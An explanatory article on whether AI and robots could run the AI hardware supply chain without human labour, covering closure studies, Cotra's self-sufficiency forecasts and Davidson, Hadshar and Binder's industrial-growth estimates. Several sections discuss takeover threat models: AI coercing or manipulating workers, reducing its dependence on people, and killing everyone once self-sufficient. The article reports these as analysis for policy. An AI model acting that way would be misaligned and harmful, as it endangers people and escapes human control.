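# Robots and the AI supply chain: could AI production sustain itself, and what can governments do?

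## What it would mean for AI to sustain its own supply chain

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and the large ones run on specialised chips in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of computers. People mine the materials for the chips, make and install the chips, supply the electricity and replace whatever breaks. Robots already do a small part of this work. If AI systems could control enough capable robots to do all of it, they could maintain and multiply their own hardware without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, calls this self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, together with their infrastructure, could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died.

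No AI system sustains its own supply chain today. Whether one could soon, and whether governments should act, depends as much on robots, factories and mines as on how intelligent the AI is.

### Robots and other machines

AI that acts in the physical world is usually called embodied AI. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define it as AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. The body can be a robot arm, a vehicle or a machine with legs. They place embodied AI in the overlap between classical factory robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and chatbots, which can reason to some extent but have no body. They also concede that the term is partly marketing, since roboticists have worked on the same problems for decades.

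Most of the argument about AI and its supply chain concerns general-purpose robots, which people can give many different physical tasks without rebuilding or reprogramming them for each. A newer kind of software for robots, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movement commands in sequence, much as a chatbot produces words. With a good enough model, a robot could plug in a cable or clear a jammed conveyor without a program written for that task. However, models that learn in simulation often fail to behave as intended in the real world, a weakness roboticists call the reality gap.

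Most robots at work today are far from that. The typical one is a jointed arm, bolted to a factory floor, that repeats a programmed weld or lift. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Mobile robots, which mostly carry goods around warehouses and plants, are a smaller market. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics (IFR, 2026).

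Humanoids have arms, hands and roughly human proportions, so they could use the tools, doors and stairs that people already use, but there are very few of them. According to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian press account of the federation's figures, buyers took about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, and many of those were used to collect training data for AI models. Factories installed about 86 times as many industrial robots that year.

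A lot of automated machinery doesn't count as a robot in any of these senses. Computer-controlled lathes, conveyor lines and the machines that print circuits on silicon each do one narrow job with little human input. A chip plant can be heavily automated with very few robot arms, so the number of robots alone is a poor measure of how far a factory could run without people.

### The AI hardware chain

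The steps that produce and power AI computers run roughly as follows.

1. Miners extract quartz, the raw material for silicon, along with copper, aluminium and the many other metals that go into chips, cables and machines.
2. Refiners purify the silicon, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into thin polished discs called wafers.
3. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds up circuits on each wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines that print the patterns with light.
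4. Packaging plants cut the wafers into separate chips and join the AI processors to memory chips, which come from fabs of their own.
5. Assembly factories mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build the boards, with power supplies and cooling parts, into servers.
6. Construction crews put up a data centre, where technicians install the servers, the network cabling and the cooling plant.
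7. Power stations and the grid supply the data centre with electricity for as long as it runs.

Cotra describes much the same sequence when she imagines robots mining quartz, making wafers, etching chips, putting up buildings and adding power sources. These steps also depend on many other industries. A lithography machine contains lenses, lasers and motors from other factories, a mining truck needs tyres, and a robot that services a fab needs spare gearboxes. The factories that make these parts need electricity and chips too. Automating seven steps would therefore require automating a much larger share of manufacturing, and it isn't obvious how large.

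### Running, replacing, expanding

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of AI chips fail each year. If robots can fix pumps and reconnect cables but nobody makes new chips, half the chips will be gone in about 13.5 years. Keeping the stock at its current size requires making new chips equal to 5% of it each year, and doubling it in a year requires 105%. In general, if a fraction *d* of the stock fails each year and the goal is to grow the stock by a fraction *g*, yearly production must be (*d* + *g*) times the existing stock.

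The largest jump in difficulty probably comes early, between maintaining existing hardware and making the first replacement chip from a fresh wafer. Maintenance takes technicians (or robots that can do their job), a stock of spare parts and a supply of power, but making a chip requires a working fab and the supply chain behind it. Expanding after that means doing the same things at a far greater scale and adding mines, fabs and power stations.

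Cotra notes that AI systems could delay physical expansion by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects these gains to run out eventually. To grow by many orders of magnitude, AI systems would then have to keep finding new materials and energy sources as the old ones became unsustainable.

She also distinguishes AI that could run the chain from AI that does run it. AI systems might be able to build and maintain power stations through robots while people still did that work. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not manage to build and deploy the necessary robots before the grid failed, although Cotra allows that they might find a creative way round this. A laboratory demonstration can help show whether AI could run the chain, but establishing whether it does requires inspecting actual mines, fabs and power stations. Cotra expects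 a murky period in between, when people still do scattered tasks along the chain and nobody is quite sure how replaceable they are.

### Closure

Closure is the engineering term for the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. The idea grew out of attempts to design machines that copy themselves.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could build another machine like itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, describes his design, which has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that describes all three. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and constructs the three units. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. This answered an old objection that a self-copying machine would have to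 carry a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's tape does not have to describe itself because the copying unit duplicates it directly.

That answered the logical objection but not the industrial one. In von Neumann's informal version, the machine floats among ready-made components and picks out the ones it needs. He warned that anyone who chooses parts that are too large will "lose the problem at the moment of defining it". For example, a robot that only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot has reproduced only in a trivial sense. His design also had no fuel supply and no way to maintain itself.

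Three decades later, a NASA team tried to do without a supply of ready-made parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design, which the team worked out in the summer of 1980. A spacecraft would land a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements, and other machinery would turn these into parts and the parts into machines, all under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the seed would produce 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one copy of itself.

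The 100-tonne mass and the one-year copying time were both assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, partly because it was about what four Apollo missions could have delivered, and its component-by-component estimates total between 63 and 146 tonnes. It called the copying time a "strawman". The study projects output of about a million tonnes a year after ten years, assuming every factory always helps to build the next one. If each factory builds only its own copy, the figure is 51,200 tonnes. The ten years are working years, and the study's growth table allows two calendar years for each.

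The team's approach to closure has held up better. The team asked whether a factory could supply its own matter, energy and information, where information means the control of every process involved. For parts, the test is to list every part in the factory and ask whether the factory could make it. Usually it couldn't make them all, so the designer adds machines to make the missing ones, and those machines contain new parts that must also be made. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines for making them add another 500 kinds, which add another 250, and so on. The total then approaches 2,000. If each round adds a fraction *r* as many new kinds as the round before, the total is 1,000/(1 − *r*), which is 10,000 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the list never ends and the factory can't achieve closure.

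The team put numbers only on raw materials. For each chemical element, the soil needed per kilogram of finished machinery is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* its concentration in the soil, and *E* the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil holds about 14 parts per million of copper. If the machines were 1% copper (an invented figure), every kilogram of machine would take about 750 kilograms of soil. The most demanding element sets the total. A factory built from just 18 elements could reach full closure on 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output, while one that used the 84 elements of 1970s American industry would need almost 3,000. Yet every version passed 90% closure somewhere between 2 and 14 kilograms. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who published the same calculation separately, concluded that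 it may well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and ship in the rest.

This figure counts atoms, so a factory could have every element that goes into a microchip and still be unable to make one. The NASA study also gives a figure for manufacturing, 90 to 96% closure, but it comes from earlier work on space factories that did not copy themselves, so it isn't an estimate for the lunar factory. The remaining 4 to 10% were nicknamed "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

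Even at 96% closure by mass, the most favourable figure, copying a 100-tonne factory requires 4 tonnes of imports. If those imports are chips and precision parts, the factory cannot produce a working copy without an outside supplier. The imports also grow with the number of factories. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones would need 4,092 tonnes of imports. If the supplier could ship only 40 tonnes a year, the system could add only ten factories a year, no matter how many already existed.

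A factory can run with few workers without achieving closure. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant, announced by the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc in 1980, in which robots would build other robots with only 100 supervisory staff. Even with no workers on the floor, such a plant would have to buy its steel, electronics and power. It resembles an early stage of the NASA team's development plan. Under that plan, a robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from only ore and soil.

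As Freitas and Gilbreath point out, the world economy as a whole already makes all its own parts, including the machines that make other machines. But it relies on human workers to do so. For AI on Earth, then, the "vitamin", the input that must come from outside the system, is mostly human labour. How much of that labour could be removed before the system stopped reproducing itself is an open question. The NASA team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

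### Four views, and why governments care

People who have studied this disagree about when it could happen and which part of it deserves attention. As of January 2026, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Davidson and Hadshar, whose work the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving summarises in a 2026 research note, foresee an "industrial explosion" in which automated factories build more automated factories once AI and robots can replace most skilled human labour. On this view, industry could come to double in size every year. Sceptics answer that people will remain necessary for decades, because the supply chain is too intricate and too much of the know-how is in workers' heads. Some US officials are more concerned with who makes robots now than with what robots may do eventually, and they regard dependence on foreign robots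 and parts as the pressing danger.

Economic growth is the most obvious reason for a government to take an interest in robots. Much of the physical economy still runs on human labour, and cheap robot labour could greatly raise living standards in whichever countries had it. Robot factories could also make weapons, which gives rival states a reason to compete over robots even if none of them cares about self-sufficient AI.

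The remaining reason is that AI's need for people acts as a safeguard. At present, an AI system that tried to do serious physical harm would mostly have to work through humans, and Coefficient Giving notes that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. An AI system that turned on the people who maintain its hardware would also risk its own survival. Robots that could run the whole chain would remove both obstacles. It is uncertain how much protection this dependence gives in the meantime because, as Cotra points out, AI systems might manipulate or coerce some people into doing the physical work, and could conceivably hold power while still relying on them.

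## The view that AI could do without human labour within about ten years

### The test

Cotra tests for self-sufficiency by imagining that a plague kills everyone and asking whether the chip plants would keep running. She chose this test because it is harder to reinterpret than the more common milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has become vague. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but some people apply the term to existing chatbots. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI, she recalls a 2024 panel where about seven of the ten speakers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them on this, they fell back on a much weaker idea of AGI.

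Cotra thinks today's AI systems clearly can't do without human labour. To do so, AI systems would have to repair and copy their own hardware, and probably cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. They might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. To keep growing, they would need to do new science, eventually going far beyond what humans know.

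### The forecast

Cotra's ten-year forecast means that if the plague came in early 2036, the AI systems would probably survive it and could keep growing for centuries. In a separate set of forecasts from January 2026, Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 at 2.5%. The main way she saw this happening was that AI would overtake the top human experts in every field within the year, then work out how to run industry with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots already built, or with other existing machines. She evidently thinks intelligence could make up for a severe shortage of robots.

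The ten-year forecast also starts with software. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, sets out three thresholds that any industry could cross:

- Adequacy is the point at which machines can produce at least something with no people involved. Farming isn't there, since tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle if every farm worker vanished.
- Parity is the point at which removing the AI would slow the industry down more than removing the people.
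- Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would raise output. Chess is already like this, because a human partner only costs a chess computer time.

She applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole hardware chain. In April 2026 she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hadn't already. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, which comes to about 2031. She writes in *Planned Obsolescence* that the resulting AI systems could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. In the 80,000 Hours interview from October 2025, she guessed that this could take as little as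 a year or two.

Self-sufficient AI would arrive somewhat after production adequacy. AI systems that could make a few chips without people would have reached production adequacy, but if their chips failed faster than they could replace them, the AI population would still shrink to zero.

Software has since moved faster than she expected. METR, the testing organisation where Cotra now works, rates AI models by the length of task they complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model in January managed software tasks of about five hours, and her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from roughly 5 to 66. Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She kept the chance of fully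 automated AI research in 2026 at about 10%, but wrote that she could no longer see a solid trend that ruled it out. These results support the early steps of her timeline, but they are much weaker evidence for the later ones because none of the tasks involves physical work.

Other forecasters expect faster or slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo also expects physical automation to advance faster than Cotra does. According to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez, he thinks superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy within months.

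### Robot brains and robot bodies

The physical half of the forecast depends heavily on whether robots mainly need better control software or better bodies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee agree that existing humanoids aren't very useful yet. Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and thinks full self-sufficiency is probably decades away. Cotra leans towards blaming the software, as she does for the slow progress of self-driving cars. According to *How fast could robot production scale up*, a study by the AI research institute Epoch AI, most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. These findings fit Cotra's view, but they would fit equally well if the main problem were the robots' hands.

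The difference matters because software is easy to copy. If robots lack only good control software, owners could install it on every suitable robot already in the world once it exists. If the hands aren't good enough, someone has to design better ones and build millions of them.

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If manufacturers build 10,000 adequate humanoids in the first year and double their output every year after that, they will have built about 2.5 million in eight years (ignoring any that wear out), which is within her ten-year window. But if developing an adequate body takes five years and production starts only then, the total after ten years will be 310,000.

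She concedes that robot bodies may be an obstacle, because their thumbs may lack dexterity and their fingers may lack sensitivity. She would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, which would help show whether nobody knows how to build one or it just isn't profitable. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, she would push back her dates for the robot route.

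### The long tail of physical tasks

The AI hardware chain includes a huge number of jobs that come up rarely or in only a few places, and engineers can't write a program for each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, by analogy with intellectual work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with a specialised method for each. AI then became able to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers had trained single models on a very broad range of text.

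She thinks physical work is following the same path. Machines built from the 1700s to the 1950s did one job each. A self-driving car can handle many different situations, but it can only drive. The next step is to train robots on many tasks at once, partly by having them imitate people and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for what works. A robot that met an unfamiliar task could then consult textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

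The analogy is weakest on data. Chatbots learned from enormous amounts of text that people had already written, and no comparable record of physical work exists. This is presumably why buyers used so many of 2025's humanoids to collect training data. Trial and error is also much more expensive in a chip plant than for a chatbot. Cotra's timeline includes a possible answer, which is AI that learns from far less data and so would need fewer examples and ruin fewer wafers. But the robot premise would then depend heavily on automated AI research coming first and producing such AI.

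### Profit and the speed of adoption

Someone would also have to pay for this automation. Cotra expects AI companies to want far more chips within a year or two than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that fabricates most advanced AI chips, is preparing to make. Designing their own chips, as Google does, doesn't solve the shortage, because TSMC still has to manufacture them. Automation would pay off mainly by allowing more chip factories to be built, and secondarily by speeding up each one. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* debate, points out that the United States lacks enough trained workers to expand chip making at home, which gives companies another reason to automate.

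This argument is convincing for fabs but less so for the factories that make tyres or gearboxes, where there is much less money to be made from a chip shortage. When Collier raised these upstream suppliers, Cotra's answer relied heavily on general-purpose robotics. If a robot can already do thousands of jobs, adding one more should cost little, even where nobody would have paid to automate that job alone. So the profit motive doesn't have to be strong everywhere, provided the robots turn out to be general enough. Otherwise people will keep doing the jobs that aren't worth automating.

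Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI and robots can do the work. AI companies face relatively little regulation and are already automating their own research as aggressively as they can. An AI company could also take over part of the supply chain itself if a supplier moved too slowly. If AI still lacks some of the necessary skills for several years, firms will have spent those years installing earlier systems, so replacing them with the newest ones should be quick.

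Cotra calls this an open research problem. Her reasons apply better to AI laboratories and chip designers than to mines and power stations, which need permits and have equipment that often lasts for decades. An AI company that bought a mine would still need the permits.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy. These measure how many people an AI population needs and how specialised those people have to be. In one example from the debate, an AI population depends on a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them. An AI population that needed a thousand experienced fab engineers would be much more dependent on people, because it couldn't easily replace an engineer who refused to cooperate.

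She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, though she says she doesn't know the number. She wants someone to go through the whole chain, list what people do and what machines do at each step, and keep the list up to date.

She cares how many human workers AI needs because tens of millions of people spread across many countries would be hard to coerce or recruit. If AI needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep it running. Robots, possibly millions of them, would do nearly all the work in mines and factories.

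The number of workers needed would have to halve about every nine months to fall from 30 million to 3,000 in ten years. If the decline were even roughly steady, a yearly count would show it long before the last worker became unnecessary. A sudden jump in what AI can do would give less warning.

### A route without robots

Cotra bases her ten-year forecast mostly on the expectation that people will automate software and physical industry in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent. She also leaves open routes other than robots. In her January essay, she imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. The essay places these machines at the end of a long industrial expansion, but in the debate she allows that something like them could come first. Superintelligent AI in a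 data centre might direct people and robots in biology laboratories until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that could reproduce.

The robot route requires millions of robots and all the industries that supply them, whereas the microscopic route requires one very difficult invention, after which the machines copy themselves. If each machine copied itself every six hours, one machine could become more than a million in five days, given enough raw material. Because the machines would bypass most of the existing supply chain, tracking robot sales or counting essential workers would give little warning.

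Bacteria copy themselves, so copying of this kind is physically possible, but it doesn't follow that such a machine could also do the computing an AI system needs, or that anyone could design one soon. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI much smarter than the best humans could invent radically new technology, and there is little evidence to settle the question. Cotra says only that she finds it hard to be confident that this route is very unlikely.

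### Self-sufficiency and takeover

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and self-sufficiency bears most directly on the worst case, in which they kill everyone. An AI system that wanted to outlast humanity would have to become self-sufficient first, or it would destroy itself too. That wouldn't deter a system that overestimated its readiness or didn't care whether it survived.

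Self-sufficient AI could also remain under human control. In her forecasts for the end of 2026, Cotra put the probability of an unrecoverable loss of control at 0.5%, a fifth of the probability she gave self-sufficiency. But she thinks that by the time AI reached production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried.

AI systems might take over before they can do without human labour, since they might hold power while still relying on people, much as human rulers do. Cotra therefore argues against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safety measures. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that out-of-control AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. That is well before Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is likely.

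The concept could still be useful in the near term. Cotra expects that if a current model attempted a takeover, it would try to reduce its dependence on people, and she suggests watching for signs of that.

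## The view that automated industry could double in size every year

Cotra mainly forecasts when machines could take over the AI hardware chain and says less about how fast the chain would grow afterwards. Davidson and Hadshar addressed that question in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note published for discussion by the research group Forethought. They concluded that the number of robots could at first double about once a year, and later much faster. In 2026 Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, used US government statistics to reach a similar figure for the whole economy.

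Both results describe what could happen once AI and robots can do every job that production requires, but neither gives a date for that. Physical output currently takes decades to double, largely because firms can build more machines but not more workers, and a new factory is useless without workers to staff it. If machines could do the workers' jobs, factories could build the additional staff as well as the additional equipment.

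### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before physical work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. In their first stage, AI would therefore direct human workers. It would monitor them through the cameras and microphones on phones they carry, advise them and coordinate whole factories.

Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold. A factor of two comes from ordinary workers performing like the best ones, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the average in studies of single firms. A factor of three comes from running every firm as well as the top firms, and another factor of two from people moving into manual work after AI has taken their office jobs. The product is twelve, which they round to ten. In the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, they allow a few years for this increase.

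The tenfold figure is probably too high. The first two factors overlap, since a top firm does well partly because it employs better workers. Ten times the output would also need roughly ten times the steel and electricity, which better instructions can't supply.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so a large set of factories would collectively copy itself, though no single robot would. This is closure at the scale of an economy, with human labour no longer needed as an outside input.

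The third stage is manufacturing by microscopic machines. Forethought calls this nanotechnology in the 2025 note and atomically precise manufacturing in a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to the flies and rats because animals with brains can behave in complicated ways, and they put the eventual limit on doubling time at days or weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's imagined machine used ready-made components. An industry that had to produce all its own inputs would have a harder task.

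### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar derive the one-year figure in two ways. They trust the estimate from factories more. For every $5.40 of buildings and equipment that US manufacturers held in 2022, they added about $2.60 of value. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. (If each new machine started producing at once, the time would be ln 2 × 5.4/2.6, or 1.4 years.)

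Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Wages make up very roughly half of production costs, and the estimate leaves out the cost of whatever would replace workers. Robots would cost less than workers, though, and could run the factories day and night, which they think more than makes up for the omission. They also think that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

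The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so if it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can spread the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, each factory must pay for itself in one year, which means it adds ten times as much to the price of each robot. Building factories in a hurry also costs more. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and Davidson and Hadshar bring it back to about one year by removing the cost of human office work from the price.

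The corrections are large compared with the resulting estimate. Davidson and Hadshar write in the main text that the first doubling would take about a year, but the appendix that derives that figure ends with "a few years". As a check, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in number about every two years at times of high demand, although people built them with help from a much larger economy that was hardly growing.

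### Why later doublings could be shorter

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Many other products have since followed the same pattern, now called Wright's law. If cost halves every *k* doublings of cumulative production *Q*, then

cost = initial cost × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−1/*k*)

where *Q*₀ is the cumulative production at the start. Cheaper machines speed up growth directly. If a robot and its share of a factory cost half as much to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

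The value of *k* differs greatly between industries. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collect, it runs from 1 to 10 in chemicals, from 2 to 10 in energy and from 1 to 2.5 in hardware. It is about 3 for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. The only figure for robots is 1, and it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

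If the first doubling takes a year and *k* is 3, the second takes about nine and a half months and the fourth takes six. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take 4.4 years instead of the ten years they would take at a constant pace, and the last doubling takes under seven weeks. The same increase takes 5.8 years if *k* is 5 and two years if *k* is 1.

Davidson and Hadshar extend the curve to the limit of what the Earth could support. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as manufacturers have ever built. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings, during which robots could keep getting cheaper. Their middle estimate for the final doubling time is a few hours. Their aggressive estimate is less than a second, which no factory could achieve, so the curve clearly stops being a useful guide before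 that point.

They also concede that the calculation covers only robots, and that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly. This matters for energy, because a robot economy can't grow faster than its power supply for long. The same 5% of sunlight is only about 550 times the 18 terawatts that the world uses now. That leaves the energy industry about nine doublings, whereas humanoids have 30, mainly because so few exist. With *k* between 2 and 10, nine doublings would cut the energy industry's costs by a factor of 2 to 23.

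### Input-output tables

Binder's calculation covers the factories, mines and power stations as well as the robots. He gives the details in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He also answers objections in a version for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which appeared that August.

The method comes from the economist Wassily Leontief, who in the 1930s began recording what every industry buys from every other. An input-output table for the United States lists how many dollars of ore, electricity and machining go into a dollar of aluminium, how many dollars of aluminium go into a dollar of aircraft, and so on. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used them to estimate how quickly industry could mobilise for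 war.

These tables cover goods that producers use up. Growth also requires goods that last, such as lathes, trucks and buildings. US statisticians also publish tables of each industry's capital stock (the equipment and structures it holds) and of depreciation (the rate at which that stock loses value through wear and age).

Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy could expand if it put all its output back into production. Binder applies that theory to the tables. In matrix form, the condition for steady growth is

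(I − A − D)*x* = *g*B*x*

where

- *x* is the list of what each industry produces in a year;
- A is the value of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its output;
- D is what the industry needs each year to replace worn-out capital, again per dollar of output;
- B is the capital it ties up per dollar of yearly output;
- *g* is the growth rate, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged.

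The left side is what the economy makes, minus what it uses up and what it needs for repairs and replacement. The right side is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at rate *g*. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest *g* for which the two sides balance, and only one mix of industries can sustain it. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or about 0.69/*g*.

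An economy with only two industries shows how this works. Making one machine a year ties up 0.8 machines and uses a tonne of steel, and making that tonne ties up another 0.4 machines. So 1.2 machines together produce one new machine a year, and each existing machine produces 1/1.2, or 0.83. If 5% of machines wear out each year, then

*g* = 1/1.2 − 0.05 = 0.78 a year

and the stock doubles in about 10.6 months.

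If robots have to run the machines, and building the robots takes a tenth as much capacity as building the machines, the same factories can equip only 1/1.1 as many new machines. *g* then falls to 1/1.32 − 0.05, or 0.71, and doubling takes just under a year. The robots are essential, but building them slows growth only a little because they are a small part of what the economy has to build.

Binder does the same for about 400 US industries, using tables from 2017, the most recent available. He adds $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants to roughly $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment. He traces each purchase through the whole supply chain, so counting the steel for a lathe also means counting the electricity for the mill and the copper for the power line.

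### The price of robots and computing

Binder estimates that a mass-produced humanoid would cost $30,000, reasoning that it contains roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. Full-size humanoids now cost several times that, though the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker every hour of the year would do about $260,000 of work, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked half the hours at half the speed, it would take about six months.

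The robots and other automated workers also need computers. Binder calculates that one eight-chip server could replace about 130 workers, based on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain. The server costs about $425,000, including the building, cooling and power supply.

At these prices, and with factories running round the clock, the von Neumann rate is 0.788 a year, which means doubling in about ten and a half months. This is Binder's central rate before other deductions. Even if robots made labour free, the rate would rise only to 0.85, because growth is limited by how fast factories, mines and power stations can reproduce themselves.

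A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing has a bigger effect, lowering the growth rate to 0.46 and raising the doubling time to a year and a half. By Binder's own figures, it removes about two-fifths of the growth rate, although he writes in his August essay that it wouldn't affect growth significantly. A tenfold increase also doesn't cover all the uncertainty about computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

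Growth rates for other rich countries are similar to the US result. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 17 of them, using coarser data and assuming factories run as they do now. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures are distorted, the rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 for the United States on the same data.

### Mines, fuel, building time and consumers

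The table gives the doubling time in years as Binder adds each further cost. "Emergency" running means operating day and night, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance. He expects a robot economy's operating hours to fall between that and running nonstop.

| How factories run | Free labour | With robots and computing | With costlier mining and fuel | With construction delays | With consumption |
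|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Full output in existing shifts | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Emergency | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Poorer metal and mineral ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 in total. Copper is the hardest case. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. People still use nearly all the copper ever mined, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining as much copper again as in all of history. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would need about twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, and one ten times today's size would need more than three times as much. Beyond that, miners would approach ore of about 0.1%, below which the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and extraction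 takes at least a hundred times the energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is a small part of the economy.

Energy matters much more. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, even at the lower costs projected for 2030.

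The table leaves out most of this. Binder's adjustment for higher mining and fuel costs is also meant to cover the switch to clean power, yet it lowers the rate only to 0.70. If the rate started at 0.45, doubling would take about 18 months, even without accounting for construction delays or consumption. The solar figure is also optimistic, because it includes only four hours of battery storage but assumes factories run all night.

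Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy expands. In the two-industry example, if every new machine takes six months to enter service, builders have to start enough machines for the larger economy that will exist six months later. This raises the capital requirement by a factor of e^(0.5*g*), where g* is the growth rate. The growth rate falls from 0.78 to about 0.58 per year, and doubling takes just over 14 months.

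Binder's table uses assumed average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay is about half the construction time, since the last materials arrive shortly before a factory opens. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average delay for buildings were two years, the central rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

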